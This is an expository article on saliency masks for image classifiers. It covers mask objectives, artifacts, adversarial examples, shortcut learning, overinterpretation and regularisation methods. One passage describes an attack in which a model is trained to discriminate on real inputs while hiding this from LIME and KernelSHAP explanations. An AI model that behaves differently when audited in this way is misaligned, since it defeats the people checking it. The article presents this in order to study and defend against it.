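# Keeping saliency masks to plausible image changes so that they do not exploit network artifacts

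## What a saliency mask is and how it can exploit the network

A saliency mask is a map laid over an image that marks the part on which an image classifier's output depends most. To make one, people replace parts of the image with something uninformative, such as flat grey or a heavy blur, and search for the smallest region whose replacement changes the output. Anyone can check the result by applying the mask, running the classifier again, and seeing whether the score drops. But the score can also drop for reasons unrelated to the object in the image, and an automatic search is very good at finding masks that cause such drops.

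### Classifiers, scores and saliency maps

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and returns a score for each category, or class, on a fixed list. The early mask experiments mostly used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, including "espresso", "flute" and "tabby cat". A typical ImageNet network takes in 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The network's last step, the softmax, turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Here $f_c(x)$ denotes the score of class $c$ on image $x$, usually that probability.

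An image classifier computes its scores from the pixels using millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell from those weights why a photograph scored 0.99 for "flute". High accuracy doesn't explain the classifier's scores either. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) describes a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in its pictures, so a classifier could get every polar bear right by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. A saliency map, which gives each pixel a number for its importance to the class score, should reveal this. People usually draw the map as a heat map over the photograph.

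In 2013, Karen Simonyan and colleagues proposed using the gradient for this. The gradient measures how fast the class score changes when a given pixel's value changes slightly. The backward pass that trains a network also computes it, so the map takes very little compute.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, objected that such a map may not describe the image at all. They treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier responds when its input varies, so the rule means only as much as the variations behind it. Their test case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

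$$f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$$

The gradient of this function is $w$ for every image, so a photograph of a robin and a photograph of an empty car park get the same saliency map. The gradient describes how the output changes when pixel values shift by arbitrary small amounts, and in a linear model the effect of a shift does not depend on the starting image. Neural networks are not linear, so their gradient maps differ from image to image. Fong and Vedaldi think this nonlinearity reduces the problem but does not remove it, and that the problem can explain why these maps look so diffuse, with strong responses in places where a person finds nothing relevant.

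To fix this, they vary a mask $m$ that multiplies the image $x_0$ pixel by pixel. Starting from $m = 1$ everywhere, they measure how the score changes as the mask begins to remove pixels. For the linear classifier, this gives $w \odot x_0$, where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The result is large only where the weight and the pixel value are both large, so the map now depends on the image.

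A pixel's importance also depends on what replaces it when it is removed. Multiplying by zero paints a pixel black. If removal means painting it some other colour $\mu$, the same calculation gives $w \odot (x_0 - \mu)$, and a black pixel that had no importance against a black fill may have a great deal against a white one. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear models, showing which saliency maps rank pixels in the order that makes the score fall fastest. When removal means setting a pixel to zero, the optimal maps include gradient times input, $w \odot x_0$. When removal means adding uniform random noise to the pixel, the plain gradient map, which Fong and Vedaldi had rejected, is optimal. Each map is correct for its own definition of removal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that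 divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input, makes the more general point that every such method relies on assumptions, which need to be reported alongside the heat map.

### The mask as an edit to the image

A mask $m$ gives every pixel $u$ a value $m(u)$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it. The replacement content is the fill. Fong and Vedaldi wanted changes that look like plausible photographs, but they had no access to the process that generates photographs, so they settled for three stand-ins: a constant colour, random noise and a blur. The first two mix the photograph with a fill $r$:

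$$\Phi(x_0;m)(u) = r(u) + m(u)\,\big(x_0(u) - r(u)\big)$$

For the constant fill, $r(u)$ is the same average colour $\mu_0$ at every pixel. For the noise fill, it is random Gaussian noise drawn separately for each pixel. The blur instead averages each pixel with its neighbours, over a wider area the lower the mask value:

$$\Phi(x_0;m)(u) = \sum_{v} g_{s(u)}(v-u)\,x_0(v), \qquad s(u) = \sigma_0\,\big(1-m(u)\big)$$

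Here $g_s$ is a Gaussian blur of width $s$. The largest width, $\sigma_0$, is 10 pixels, enough to make a photograph hard to recognise. Where $m(u) = 1$ the blur has zero width and the pixel stays as it was. (The published formula has the width growing with $m(u)$, which would blur exactly the pixels the mask should keep; the version above follows the convention of the other two fills.)

Filling a region with a constant colour or noise removes what was there but leaves sharp contrasts at the border. Blurring is gentler, so it sometimes removes very little. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a seashore or a mountain range survives blurring rather well because it has few fine details to lose. Later work replaced all these fills with content from generative models.

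With the edit in place, finding a mask becomes an optimisation problem. Deletion looks for the smallest region whose replacement makes the class score collapse:

$$m^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{m}\; \lambda\,\|\mathbf{1}-m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0;m))$$

The term $\|\mathbf{1}-m\|_1$ adds up how much of the image the mask replaces, and the number $\lambda$ sets the price of replacing it. Preservation looks for the smallest region that keeps the score up when everything else goes:

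$$m^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{m}\; \lambda\,\|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0;m))$$

The two can give quite different regions for the same picture. Dabkowski and Gal ran both on a photograph of seals. The preserved region was tiny and showed parts of one seal's face, with whiskers. A person would have struggled to name the animal from it, but the classifier was more than 90% confident. The deleted region was much larger, as one would expect, since any seal left in view could keep the score high. They wanted a mask that met both goals, so they combined both terms in one objective. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) still uses this approach, for text as well as images.

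There are too many possible masks to try them all. Because mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the optimiser can compute how the objective changes with each value, move all the values a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeat. Fong and Vedaldi took 300 such steps per image. In their opening example, which also used penalties on the mask's shape, blurring the region found this way reduced the probability of "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

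### Masks that remove nothing recognisable

Neither objective contains anything about objects. For the linear classifier, with a greyscale image and a constant fill, the deletion objective splits into a separate decision for each pixel. The best mask replaces pixel $u$ whenever $w_u\,(x_0(u) - \mu_0)$ is greater than $\lambda$, regardless of whether it replaces the neighbouring pixels, so it may consist of scattered, unconnected dots.

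Deletion produced stranger masks on deep networks. Fong and Vedaldi ran it on a photograph of a cup of espresso, using GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from Google. They applied the constant, noise and blur fills jointly and optimised the mask to lower the five highest class scores. The probability of "espresso" fell from 0.9964 to 0.0000, and the resulting mask had highly structured swirls along the rim of the cup.

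Fong and Vedaldi's other example is a maypole against the sky, with a constant fill. The mask left the pole alone and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, yet the probability of "maypole" fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000. Someone who trusted this mask would conclude that the network recognises maypoles by the sky around them. Both runs already included small penalties on the mask's area and jaggedness, so weak penalties do not always prevent the problem. They found constant and noise fills more prone to it than blur, because those fills let the mask create hard colour contrasts.

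Dabkowski and Gal went further and made a mask whose effect a person can hardly detect. They started from a photograph that the classifier confidently labelled "tabby cat", multiplied it by the mask, and got an image that looks almost the same and no longer gets the label. To understand how a mask can do this, write the product as

$$x_0 \odot m = x_0 - (1-m)\odot x_0$$

If every mask value is just below 1, the whole image stays visible but each pixel is slightly darker, by an amount the optimiser sets individually. The mask is then a faint pattern over the whole image and no longer marks a region. It meets the deletion objective very well, because the score collapses and the total amount removed is small, but it is useless for explaining why the network classified the image as "tabby cat".

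### Adversarial examples and the gradient

The tabby cat mask is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a network get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a network misclassify an image with a hardly perceptible change, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a different network trained on other data, so a quirk of one training run can't easily explain the error.

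Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only the linear classifier. Add a small change $\eta$ to the image. The output becomes

$$\langle w, x + \eta\rangle = \langle w, x\rangle + \langle w, \eta\rangle$$

Suppose a linear model takes an image as input, and no value in the image may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The output rises most when every value changes by the full $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the image has $n$ values and the weights have average size $a$, the output rises by $\varepsilon a n$, which grows with the size of the image even though the limit on each value stays fixed. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used $\varepsilon = 0.007$ for GoogLeNet, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. With 150,528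 values, the output of a linear model would shift by about $1{,}054\,a$, roughly as much as if a thousand values had each changed by 1.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because its positive and negative contributions cancel out on average. The change has to align with the weights, and in a deep network the gradient gives this alignment at each step. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for small aligned changes to add up in the same way, and the success of their one-step attack along the sign of the gradient supports this.

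A mask search uses the same gradient for much the same purpose. It has less freedom than an attacker, since a mask can only move a pixel towards its fill, and one mask value applies to all three colours. But at full resolution it still sets 50,176 values, and the basic objective lets it set each one separately. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) make saliency maps from thousands of random masks without using a gradient. They too warn that masking pixels independently may have adversarial effects, and they draw their masks on a coarse grid partly for this reason.

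Deletion is easier than preservation to satisfy in this way. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) point out that a deletion search on ImageNet succeeds if it raises the score of any of the 999 other classes, and that the input offers a great many ways to do so. Preservation has to keep up the score of one particular class, which is harder to do by accident. Chang and colleagues saw artifacts in both kinds of map, but more in the deletion maps, especially when the fill was the mean colour. They suspect that the 999 classes are the cause, but mention that background texture may simply be easier for a generative model to fill in.

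Fong and Vedaldi attribute these weak spots to training. A network learns to separate classes on natural photographs, and an image with swirls of grey and noise around a cup has a negligible probability of appearing among them. Such an image is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, so training did not constrain the network's output for it. Brinner and Zarrieß think that unconstrained optimisation of an input will inevitably produce such inputs. A natural perturbation, by contrast, is a change that yields an image likely to occur under the distribution the classifier was trained on, such as the same sky without a maypole.

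Newer networks still have this problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of image space a network gives to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident of the chosen class. After collecting many such images, they estimated the number of independent directions in which the images vary. For ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, this was over 130,000 of the 150,528 available. For natural photographs of a single class, it was about 20. A set that spreads in nearly every direction passes close to every point, so any photograph has images near it that the network confidently assigns to some other class. Even the most robust networks they examined were still far from the figure for natural photographs. They did not study masks,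 but a deletion search needs only one such nearby image that its fill can produce, and their result suggests that every photograph has many nearby.

### Mask artifacts, fill artifacts and shortcuts

When a mask lands somewhere unexpected, there are three quite different things that may have happened.

A mask may change the network's output because its shape forms a pattern, even though it removes no recognisable evidence. This is a mask artifact, and the swirls on the espresso cup are the standard example. Redrawing the mask with a plain outline around the same area should remove the effect.

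A fill artifact comes from the replacement content and can occur without an optimiser. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 classified the result as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", and was wrong whether they removed the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. These errors make some sense, since a picture covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword. When half the patches were removed from many images, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Colour alone can also cause an artifact. Dabkowski and Gal note that a green fill may count as evidence for grass, and so for animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. Picard and colleagues found that when they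 gave a classifier images containing only fill, it made confident predictions for most of the fills they tried.

The last possibility is a shortcut, a real regularity in the training data that the classifier uses and a person would not expect. A mask that reveals a shortcut is working as intended, even if it looks odd. Fong and Vedaldi's mask for a picture labelled "chocolate sauce" landed on a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, as one would expect. When they covered the jar by hand with a plain box, the probability of "chocolate sauce" fell from 0.610 to 0.351, and when they covered the spoon it fell to 0.015. A plain box has no intricate outline, so the mask's shape cannot explain the result. They guessed that ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, and looking through some of the pictures seemed to confirm it. A classifier that uses snow to identify polar bears,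 Dabkowski and Gal's example, would also be using a shortcut.

Real cases can belong to more than one of these categories. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas, which a classifier may well label "balloon". That label depends on both the outline, which comes from the mask, and the empty background, which comes from the fill. Changing the fill while keeping the region the same helps to distinguish the causes, but it isn't conclusive. If an effect disappears when blur replaces grey, it may have been an artifact of the grey, or the blur may have left the evidence in place.

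### Three measures of a mask

Researchers compare masks using several metrics. One is localisation error, the share of images in which a box drawn around the salient region overlaps the labelled object too little. The box usually fails if its overlap with the labelled box is no more than half of the total area the two cover. As a baseline, a box around the whole image fails on 59.7% of ImageNet's validation images.

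Dabkowski and Gal introduced the saliency metric, which leaves the human labelling of objects out of it. Cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, enlarge it to the classifier's input size, and compute

$$s(a,p) = \log\big(\max(a,\,0.05)\big) - \log p$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ the class probability on the crop. Lower is better: a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.5 gives about −0.69. They crop rather than mask so that a pattern in the mask cannot affect the result, and the floor of 0.05 keeps tiny crops from producing wild values.

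The deletion score, from Petsiuk and colleagues, is the area under the curve of class probability as pixels are removed step by step, from most to least salient. Lower is again better, since a good map should rank the decisive pixels near the top. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) still computes such curves, using the training set's median colour as the fill to limit out-of-distribution effects. But the fill's problems also affect the score. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a test on maps of defects in silicon wafers, changing the fill from zero to blur moved one network from first place among four to third.

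## Deciding whether artifacts belong in the explanation

Anyone making a mask has to decide early on whether to describe how the classifier behaves on ordinary images or to find everything that can change its output. The swirls on the espresso cup are a real discovery only for the second purpose, and they get in the way of the first. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artifacts explain part of what the network does, but they chose the first purpose because they wanted to describe the network "under normal operating conditions".

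### The case for leaving artifacts out

Their framework gives this choice a precise form. The error of an explanatory rule $Q$ is the share of images on which it predicts the classifier's response wrongly:

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q \text{ is wrong about } f(x)\}\big]$$

The result depends on $p$, the distribution the images come from. If $p$ covers ordinary photographs and artifacts make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, getting every artifact wrong adds at most $\varepsilon$ to a rule's error. Fong and Vedaldi argue that $\varepsilon$ is negligible in normal use. But if an attacker supplies the images, the attacker chooses $p$, and the same rule could be wrong every time.

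Sarpong and Commey object to artifacts on other grounds. They call a classifier's behaviour far from its training data "extrapolation, not interpretation". They also describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and KernelSHAP, two popular methods that explain a prediction by querying the model on altered inputs. The attackers trained a model that discriminates on real data but not on the implausible inputs these methods create, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. The remedy is to keep the queries plausible, but that requires a second model to generate them, and that model has to be checked too.

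### The case for keeping them

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial patterns are real regularities in the data. It calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and non-robust if a small adversarial change can destroy that correlation. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use a faint texture as readily as a tail or ears.

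Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image imperceptibly until a trained network put it in another class, then relabelled it with that class. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it still reached good accuracy on the unmodified test images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class. They conclude that explanation methods designed to favour results that make sense to people hide features the network uses.

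Not every artifact is of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples, built by Preetum Nakkiran, that exploit no such features, and a new network trained on them learns nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are. If they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

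A prior based on a generative model can also hide things that the model can't draw. *ProDG* (2026), which generates typical images of a class from a classifier's weights, may fail to show a concept that its image generator has not learned. A mask that takes its fill from a generator could miss things for the same reason. But looking for faults doesn't require unnatural images. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) attacked ImageNet classifiers by changing an image generator's internal representation, which produced visible changes that a person can interpret. They used these changes to guess which wrong associations a network had learned, then tested the guesses by pasting one natural image into another to cause a particular mistake.

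### Classifiers that need only a few pixels

The best-known argument against human-looking masks comes from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They say that a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant. To look for this, they search for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class probability above a threshold $\tau$ when the dataset's mean colour replaces all the others:

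$$f_c(x \odot m) \ge \tau$$

This preservation search puts no penalty on the mask's shape. Every mask value is either 0 or 1, and the image is normalised so that zero is the mean colour.

The original procedure tries removing each remaining pixel in turn, permanently removes the one whose loss reduces confidence least, and starts again. A 299 by 299 ImageNet image has 89,401 pixels, so finding one subset would take about 4 billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues introduced Batched Gradient SIS to reduce this number. It computes the derivative of the confidence with respect to every mask value in a single backward pass, then removes the 100 pixels with the lowest derivatives, whose loss should reduce confidence least or raise it. It repeats this until the image is empty, which takes about 900 passes, and records the order. Finally, it puts the pixels back, last removed first, until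 the confidence reaches $\tau$. The subset may be larger than necessary, but it is sufficient because the network's confidence on it has been measured directly.

On CIFAR-10, where the slower procedure is practical, three standard networks needed on average between 2.2% and 2.5% of the pixels, or about 25 pixels, to stay at least 99% confident. Carter and colleagues then kept the top 5% of pixels in every test image. A ResNet18 that scored about 95.2% on full images scored 94.8% on these fragments, and all three networks were slightly more confident on the fragments than on the full images. Four people who looked at 100 such fragments got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. The small number of pixels the networks need is more surprising than their accuracy, because the search picks pixels that preserve the network's own prediction.

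The ImageNet experiment used Inception v3 with a threshold of 90%. The average pixel subset covered 9.1% of the image, and across 1,000 validation images the chosen pixels clustered along the borders. In a pizza image, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. In a giant panda image they included bamboo, and in a traffic light image they were in the sky. A network trained to resist adversarial examples also overinterpreted CIFAR-10 images, so this training does not eliminate the problem.

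### Whether training on the pixels proves a shortcut

Scattered pixels on a flat background are as far from the training data as the marks in the maypole's sky, so these subsets might be artifacts. To check, Carter and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on only the subsets. With 5% of each CIFAR-10 image, the new networks scored between 92.5% and 95.0% on the matching subsets of test images. With 10% of each ImageNet image, a new Inception v3 scored 71.4%, compared with 77.2% for the original on full images. Those pixels were the 10% that the search ranked highest anywhere in the image, so the experiment did not test a strip of border on its own.

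There is a plausible argument that these pixels reveal a shortcut rather than a mask artifact. A mask artifact exploits the particular weights of one trained network, and a new network starts with different weights. If the new network can learn to classify from these pixels and then succeed on unseen images, the link between pixels and label must hold across the dataset. The pixels also have their original values, so they contain nothing that was added to the image.

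A search that looks at the whole image chooses which pixels to keep, even for test images, and that choice can reveal the class even if the pixel values do not. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a simple example from text, in which an "explanation" selects a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. A second model can recover every prediction from the punctuation alone. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found the same problem in images of handwritten digits. A selector that kept a single pixel per image let its partner network identify the digit with 96.0% accuracy, because the two had trained together and the pixel's position had come to encode the digit. A choice of 51 pixels out of 1,024 can encode almost 290 bits, and identifying one of ten classes takes fewer than four.

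Carter and colleagues did not train their search together with the new networks, so nothing pushed it towards encoding the class in the mask's shape. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed that a mask's shape can reveal the class even without such training. They computed ordinary saliency maps for CIFAR-10, turned them into binary masks, and trained a classifier on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Their masks came from different saliency methods, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to Carter and colleagues' masks.

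The cross-training results of Carter and colleagues look a lot like such a leak. They trained each type of network on subsets chosen by each of the others:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

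The accuracy depends mostly on which network chose the pixels and hardly at all on which network was trained on them. ResNet20 does better on the 5% of pixels chosen by ResNet18 (94.9%) than on complete images (92.5%). Carter and colleagues take the table as evidence that the pixel subsets contain no features specific to one model. The same results would also be expected if the new networks were learning to reproduce the first network's predictions, including its mistakes. Without retraining on the subsets, a second ResNet18 trained on the same full images classified only 25.8% of the first one's subsets correctly.

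Random pixels are a useful control because their positions reveal nothing about the class. New networks trained on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image scored 50% to 54%. Sparse pixels therefore contain considerable information about the class, but the remaining 40 points or so could come from better pixels or from the leak. On ImageNet, networks scored 64.5% with a random 10% of pixels and 71.4% with the selected pixels. The right class was among the top five guesses slightly more often with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%). A random 10% of an ImageNet image has about as many pixels as a 95 by 95 thumbnail, and a network that learns from a thumbnail need not be using anything a person would find strange.

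A cleaner test would apply the selecting network only to the training images, as Ilyas and colleagues did in their mislabelled-dataset experiment. Carter and colleagues tested their subset-trained networks on full CIFAR-10 images, and the two ResNets scored about 21%. But they note that full images are out-of-distribution inputs for such networks, so the low score doesn't settle the matter either. Jethani and colleagues suggest training the evaluating network on randomly masked images, whose masks carry no information about the label, and then testing it on the selected pixels. Carter and colleagues trained networks on random subsets but don't report how those networks performed on the selected ones.

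Successfully training a new network on the pixels rules out the explanation that they exploit a single network's weights and have no regular relation to the label. It does not rule out a mask artifact, because a new network can learn to predict the label from the mask's shape. For CIFAR-10, the shortcut explanation remains possible but unproven.

The border pattern is even weaker evidence. On CIFAR-10, one network's subsets gathered along the bottom edge only because of how the search broke ties, and with random tie-breaking they moved towards the centre. Batched Gradient SIS also produced edge-heavy subsets on this dataset where the slower search had not. As Carter and colleagues reply, every subset is sufficient whichever search found it, but that doesn't mean the network relies on those pixels when given the whole image. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image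 Classification* (2025) separates sufficiency from reliance by looking for pixels that are enough for the label "ladybug" and whose removal also changes the label, in one example to "leaf beetle".

Newer classifiers can also recognize an image from a small fraction of its pixels. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, looked for minimal sufficient sets of pixels in 15 ImageNet models, using a search that needs no gradient and works down from large blocks. EVA Giant, a model with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4% of the image on average, while Inception V3 needed 23.9%. They cite earlier tests in which sets found by this search almost always lay on the object or overlapped it, which suggests that the border pixels found earlier were partly a result of the gradient search. They also found that misclassified images need larger sets,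 by about 2.6% of the image, whereas Carter and colleagues had found smaller ones. The meaning of a small set is unclear. Kelly and colleagues think it may indicate overfitting, but also that it shows a model handles mostly blank images well.

### Spoons and adversarial images

The spoon in the "chocolate sauce" picture is a much better-supported shortcut than the border pixels. Fong and Vedaldi found it with a blurred fill and a smooth mask, so a search designed to avoid artifacts can still reveal an unexpected shortcut. They then confirmed it by covering the spoon by hand with a plain box. The same kind of test can also count against a saliency map. When another method highlighted the back bumper of a truck, they blurred the bumper and the probability of the truck's class rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Classifiers still depend on context, as in the spoon example. *UNBOX* (2026), which generates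 images that a classifier scores highly, found a classifier that recognised daisies by the vegetation behind them.

Masks can also reveal artifacts that someone has added to an image. Fong and Vedaldi computed masks for adversarial versions of photographs, and these looked abnormal next to the masks for clean photographs. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, to tell the two kinds of mask apart, using 4,000 images for training and 1,000 for validation, and it was right 93.6% of the time. Applying the masks to the adversarial images also restored the classifier's original label in 40.64% of 5,000 cases.

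This test used a single attack that the detector had already seen in training, and the attacker did not try to evade the detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) used a different kind of attribution and tried four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. Its detector ranked a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the attack. This measure differs from accuracy, so the results don't show which detector is better.

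### Which purpose needs which search

An explanation meant to show a user what in a photograph led to its label should leave artifacts out. The user's next photograph will almost certainly not contain grey swirls, so a mask that depends on them is no help in predicting how the network will label it. To keep artifacts out, the search should use plausible changes to the image and a mask too simple to form a pattern of its own. The explanation should also state plainly which changes the search allowed, an item on Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist.

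Someone checking a dataset for shortcuts also needs plausible changes, but must not steer the mask towards the object. Carter and colleagues are right that a method rewarded for matching human expectations can make a bad classifier look sensible. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes using a counterfactual, a slightly altered image that gets a different label. If the altered feature has no causal connection to the class, the classifier may have learned a shortcut. A smooth mask can mark a spoon but not 25 scattered pixels, so a thorough check also needs an unconstrained search, with controls for information revealed by the choice of pixels itself.

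For security, artifacts are the main thing to look for. An attacker can send images that no camera would produce, so a search limited to natural images would miss the inputs that matter.

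## Constraining the shape of the mask

A mask that sets 50,176 values independently can form intricate patterns, such as swirls on a cup. The simplest remedies keep an ordinary fill such as grey, noise or blur, and restrict the mask so that these patterns are hard or impossible to form. They don't need a model of natural images, and several mask methods from 2025 and 2026 still use them. However, the restrictions may also prevent the mask from matching the shape of the evidence in the image.

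### Penalties, a coarse mask and jitter

To the area penalty of the basic deletion objective, Fong and Vedaldi added total variation (a penalty on differences between adjacent mask values), a low-resolution mask and random shifts. Their full objective is

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda_1\|\mathbf{1}-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau);M))\big]$$

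The optimiser adjusts a small mask $m$ of 28 by 28 cells. Enlarging $m$ eightfold and blurring it gives $M$, the full-size mask that edits the image. The vector $\nabla m(u)$ holds the differences between cell $u$ and its neighbours. Total variation is the sum of these differences, each raised to the power $\beta$. The shift $\tau$ is a random number of pixels from 0 to 3, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ averages over the shifts.

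By default, Fong and Vedaldi used a blur fill, set $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ and $\beta = 3$, and ran 300 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent. They started with the mask as the smallest central disc that, when blurred, produced 99% of the score drop from blurring the whole image.

Total variation depends on how the removed parts are arranged, which the area penalty ignores. A 4 by 4 mask has 24 pairs of adjacent pixels. In a checkerboard of ones and zeros, which keeps 8 pixels, every pair differs by 1, so the squared differences add up to 24. A mask that keeps the top two rows also keeps 8 pixels, but only the four pairs along the boundary differ, so its sum is 4. Both masks have the same area penalty, but the checkerboard's total variation penalty is six times as large.

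Dabkowski and Gal square the differences, Fong and Vedaldi cube them by default, and *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) uses absolute values. The choice has a large effect on softer masks:

| 4 by 4 mask | Sum of mask values | Absolute differences | Squared | Cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of 1 and 0 | 8 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Two rows of 1, two rows of 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
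| Ramp: rows of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 | 8 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Faint checkerboard of 1 and 0.9 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.024 |

Squaring or cubing the differences between neighboring mask values penalizes a gradual edge less than a sharp one, which helps to explain why these masks look blurry. It also leaves faint patterns almost unpenalized. On a 224 by 224 mask, a checkerboard of 1 and 0.99, which resembles the tabby cat mask, would add only about 0.001 to Fong and Vedaldi's objective through total variation, while the class probability can fall by almost 1.

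The coarse grid blocks patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next, because each cell is eight pixels wide. It also leaves the optimiser only 784 values to set. Jitter also works against fine patterns, which have to line up with details of the image. A shift of three pixels ruins that alignment but hardly moves an eight-pixel cell. Fong and Vedaldi themselves argue for jitter on the grounds that an explanation should generalise, so it should not depend on the details of a single mask.

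The penalties alone do not prevent artifacts. The run that produced the maypole mask used the default $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\beta$, but it also used a constant fill and targeted the five highest class scores. Fong and Vedaldi report results only for the combined measures, so it is hard to tell which of them keeps the default masks free of artifacts.

They checked whether the finished masks depend on fine detail or on the blur fill. They blurred the masks further, thresholded them so that every value was 0 or 1, and applied them to 5,000 images with each of the three fills. The scores fell quickly with all three. A delicate pattern that works only with one fill would fail this test, though a coarse one might pass.

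Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their masks often missed very small objects, and they attribute this to the area and total variation penalties. In the pointing game, a saliency map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the named class. Their masks scored 37.5% on about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Always pointing at the centre scored 27.9%, and simply moving a soft blurred disc around the image scored 45.4%.

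### Random fills and a network that predicts masks

If the fill is always the same, an optimiser can exploit it, for instance by making a grey region whose shape resembles something. Dabkowski and Gal therefore drew a new fill for each edit, using a strongly blurred copy of the photograph half the time and a random flat colour with added noise otherwise. A pattern that works only against blur, or only against one colour, then fails much of the time. They write that this greatly improved their masks, but give no figures. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* includes a similar term, which requires the classifier to keep its original label when the pixels outside the mask change at random.

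Dabkowski and Gal also stopped searching for a separate mask for each image. They found that such a search overfits the photograph, so it needs a heavy total variation penalty, and the penalty then makes the mask blurry and imprecise. Instead, they trained a second network that takes an image and a class and produces a mask in a single pass. Its training objective combines preservation and deletion:

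$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2\,\bar m - \log f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)) + \lambda_3\, f_c(\Phi(x_0;\mathbf{1}-m))^{\lambda_4}$$

Here TV is total variation with squared differences and $\bar m$ is the average mask value. The values of $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ were 10, 0.001, 5 and 0.3. Because the exponent is below 1, the loss still pushes down the deleted image's probability when it is already small. Training used 250,000 ImageNet photographs. In 30% of training examples, Dabkowski and Gal requested a false class and applied only the area penalty. Without this step, the network ignored the requested class and always masked the most prominent object.

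Dabkowski and Gal describe the masking network itself as a kind of regulariser, something that favours simple solutions. An adversarial pattern normally has to fit one photograph. To produce such patterns for any photograph, the network would have to calculate each one from the image with a single set of weights and, once trained, without access to the classifier. They accept that it could learn to do this in theory, but say that it is not easy in practice.

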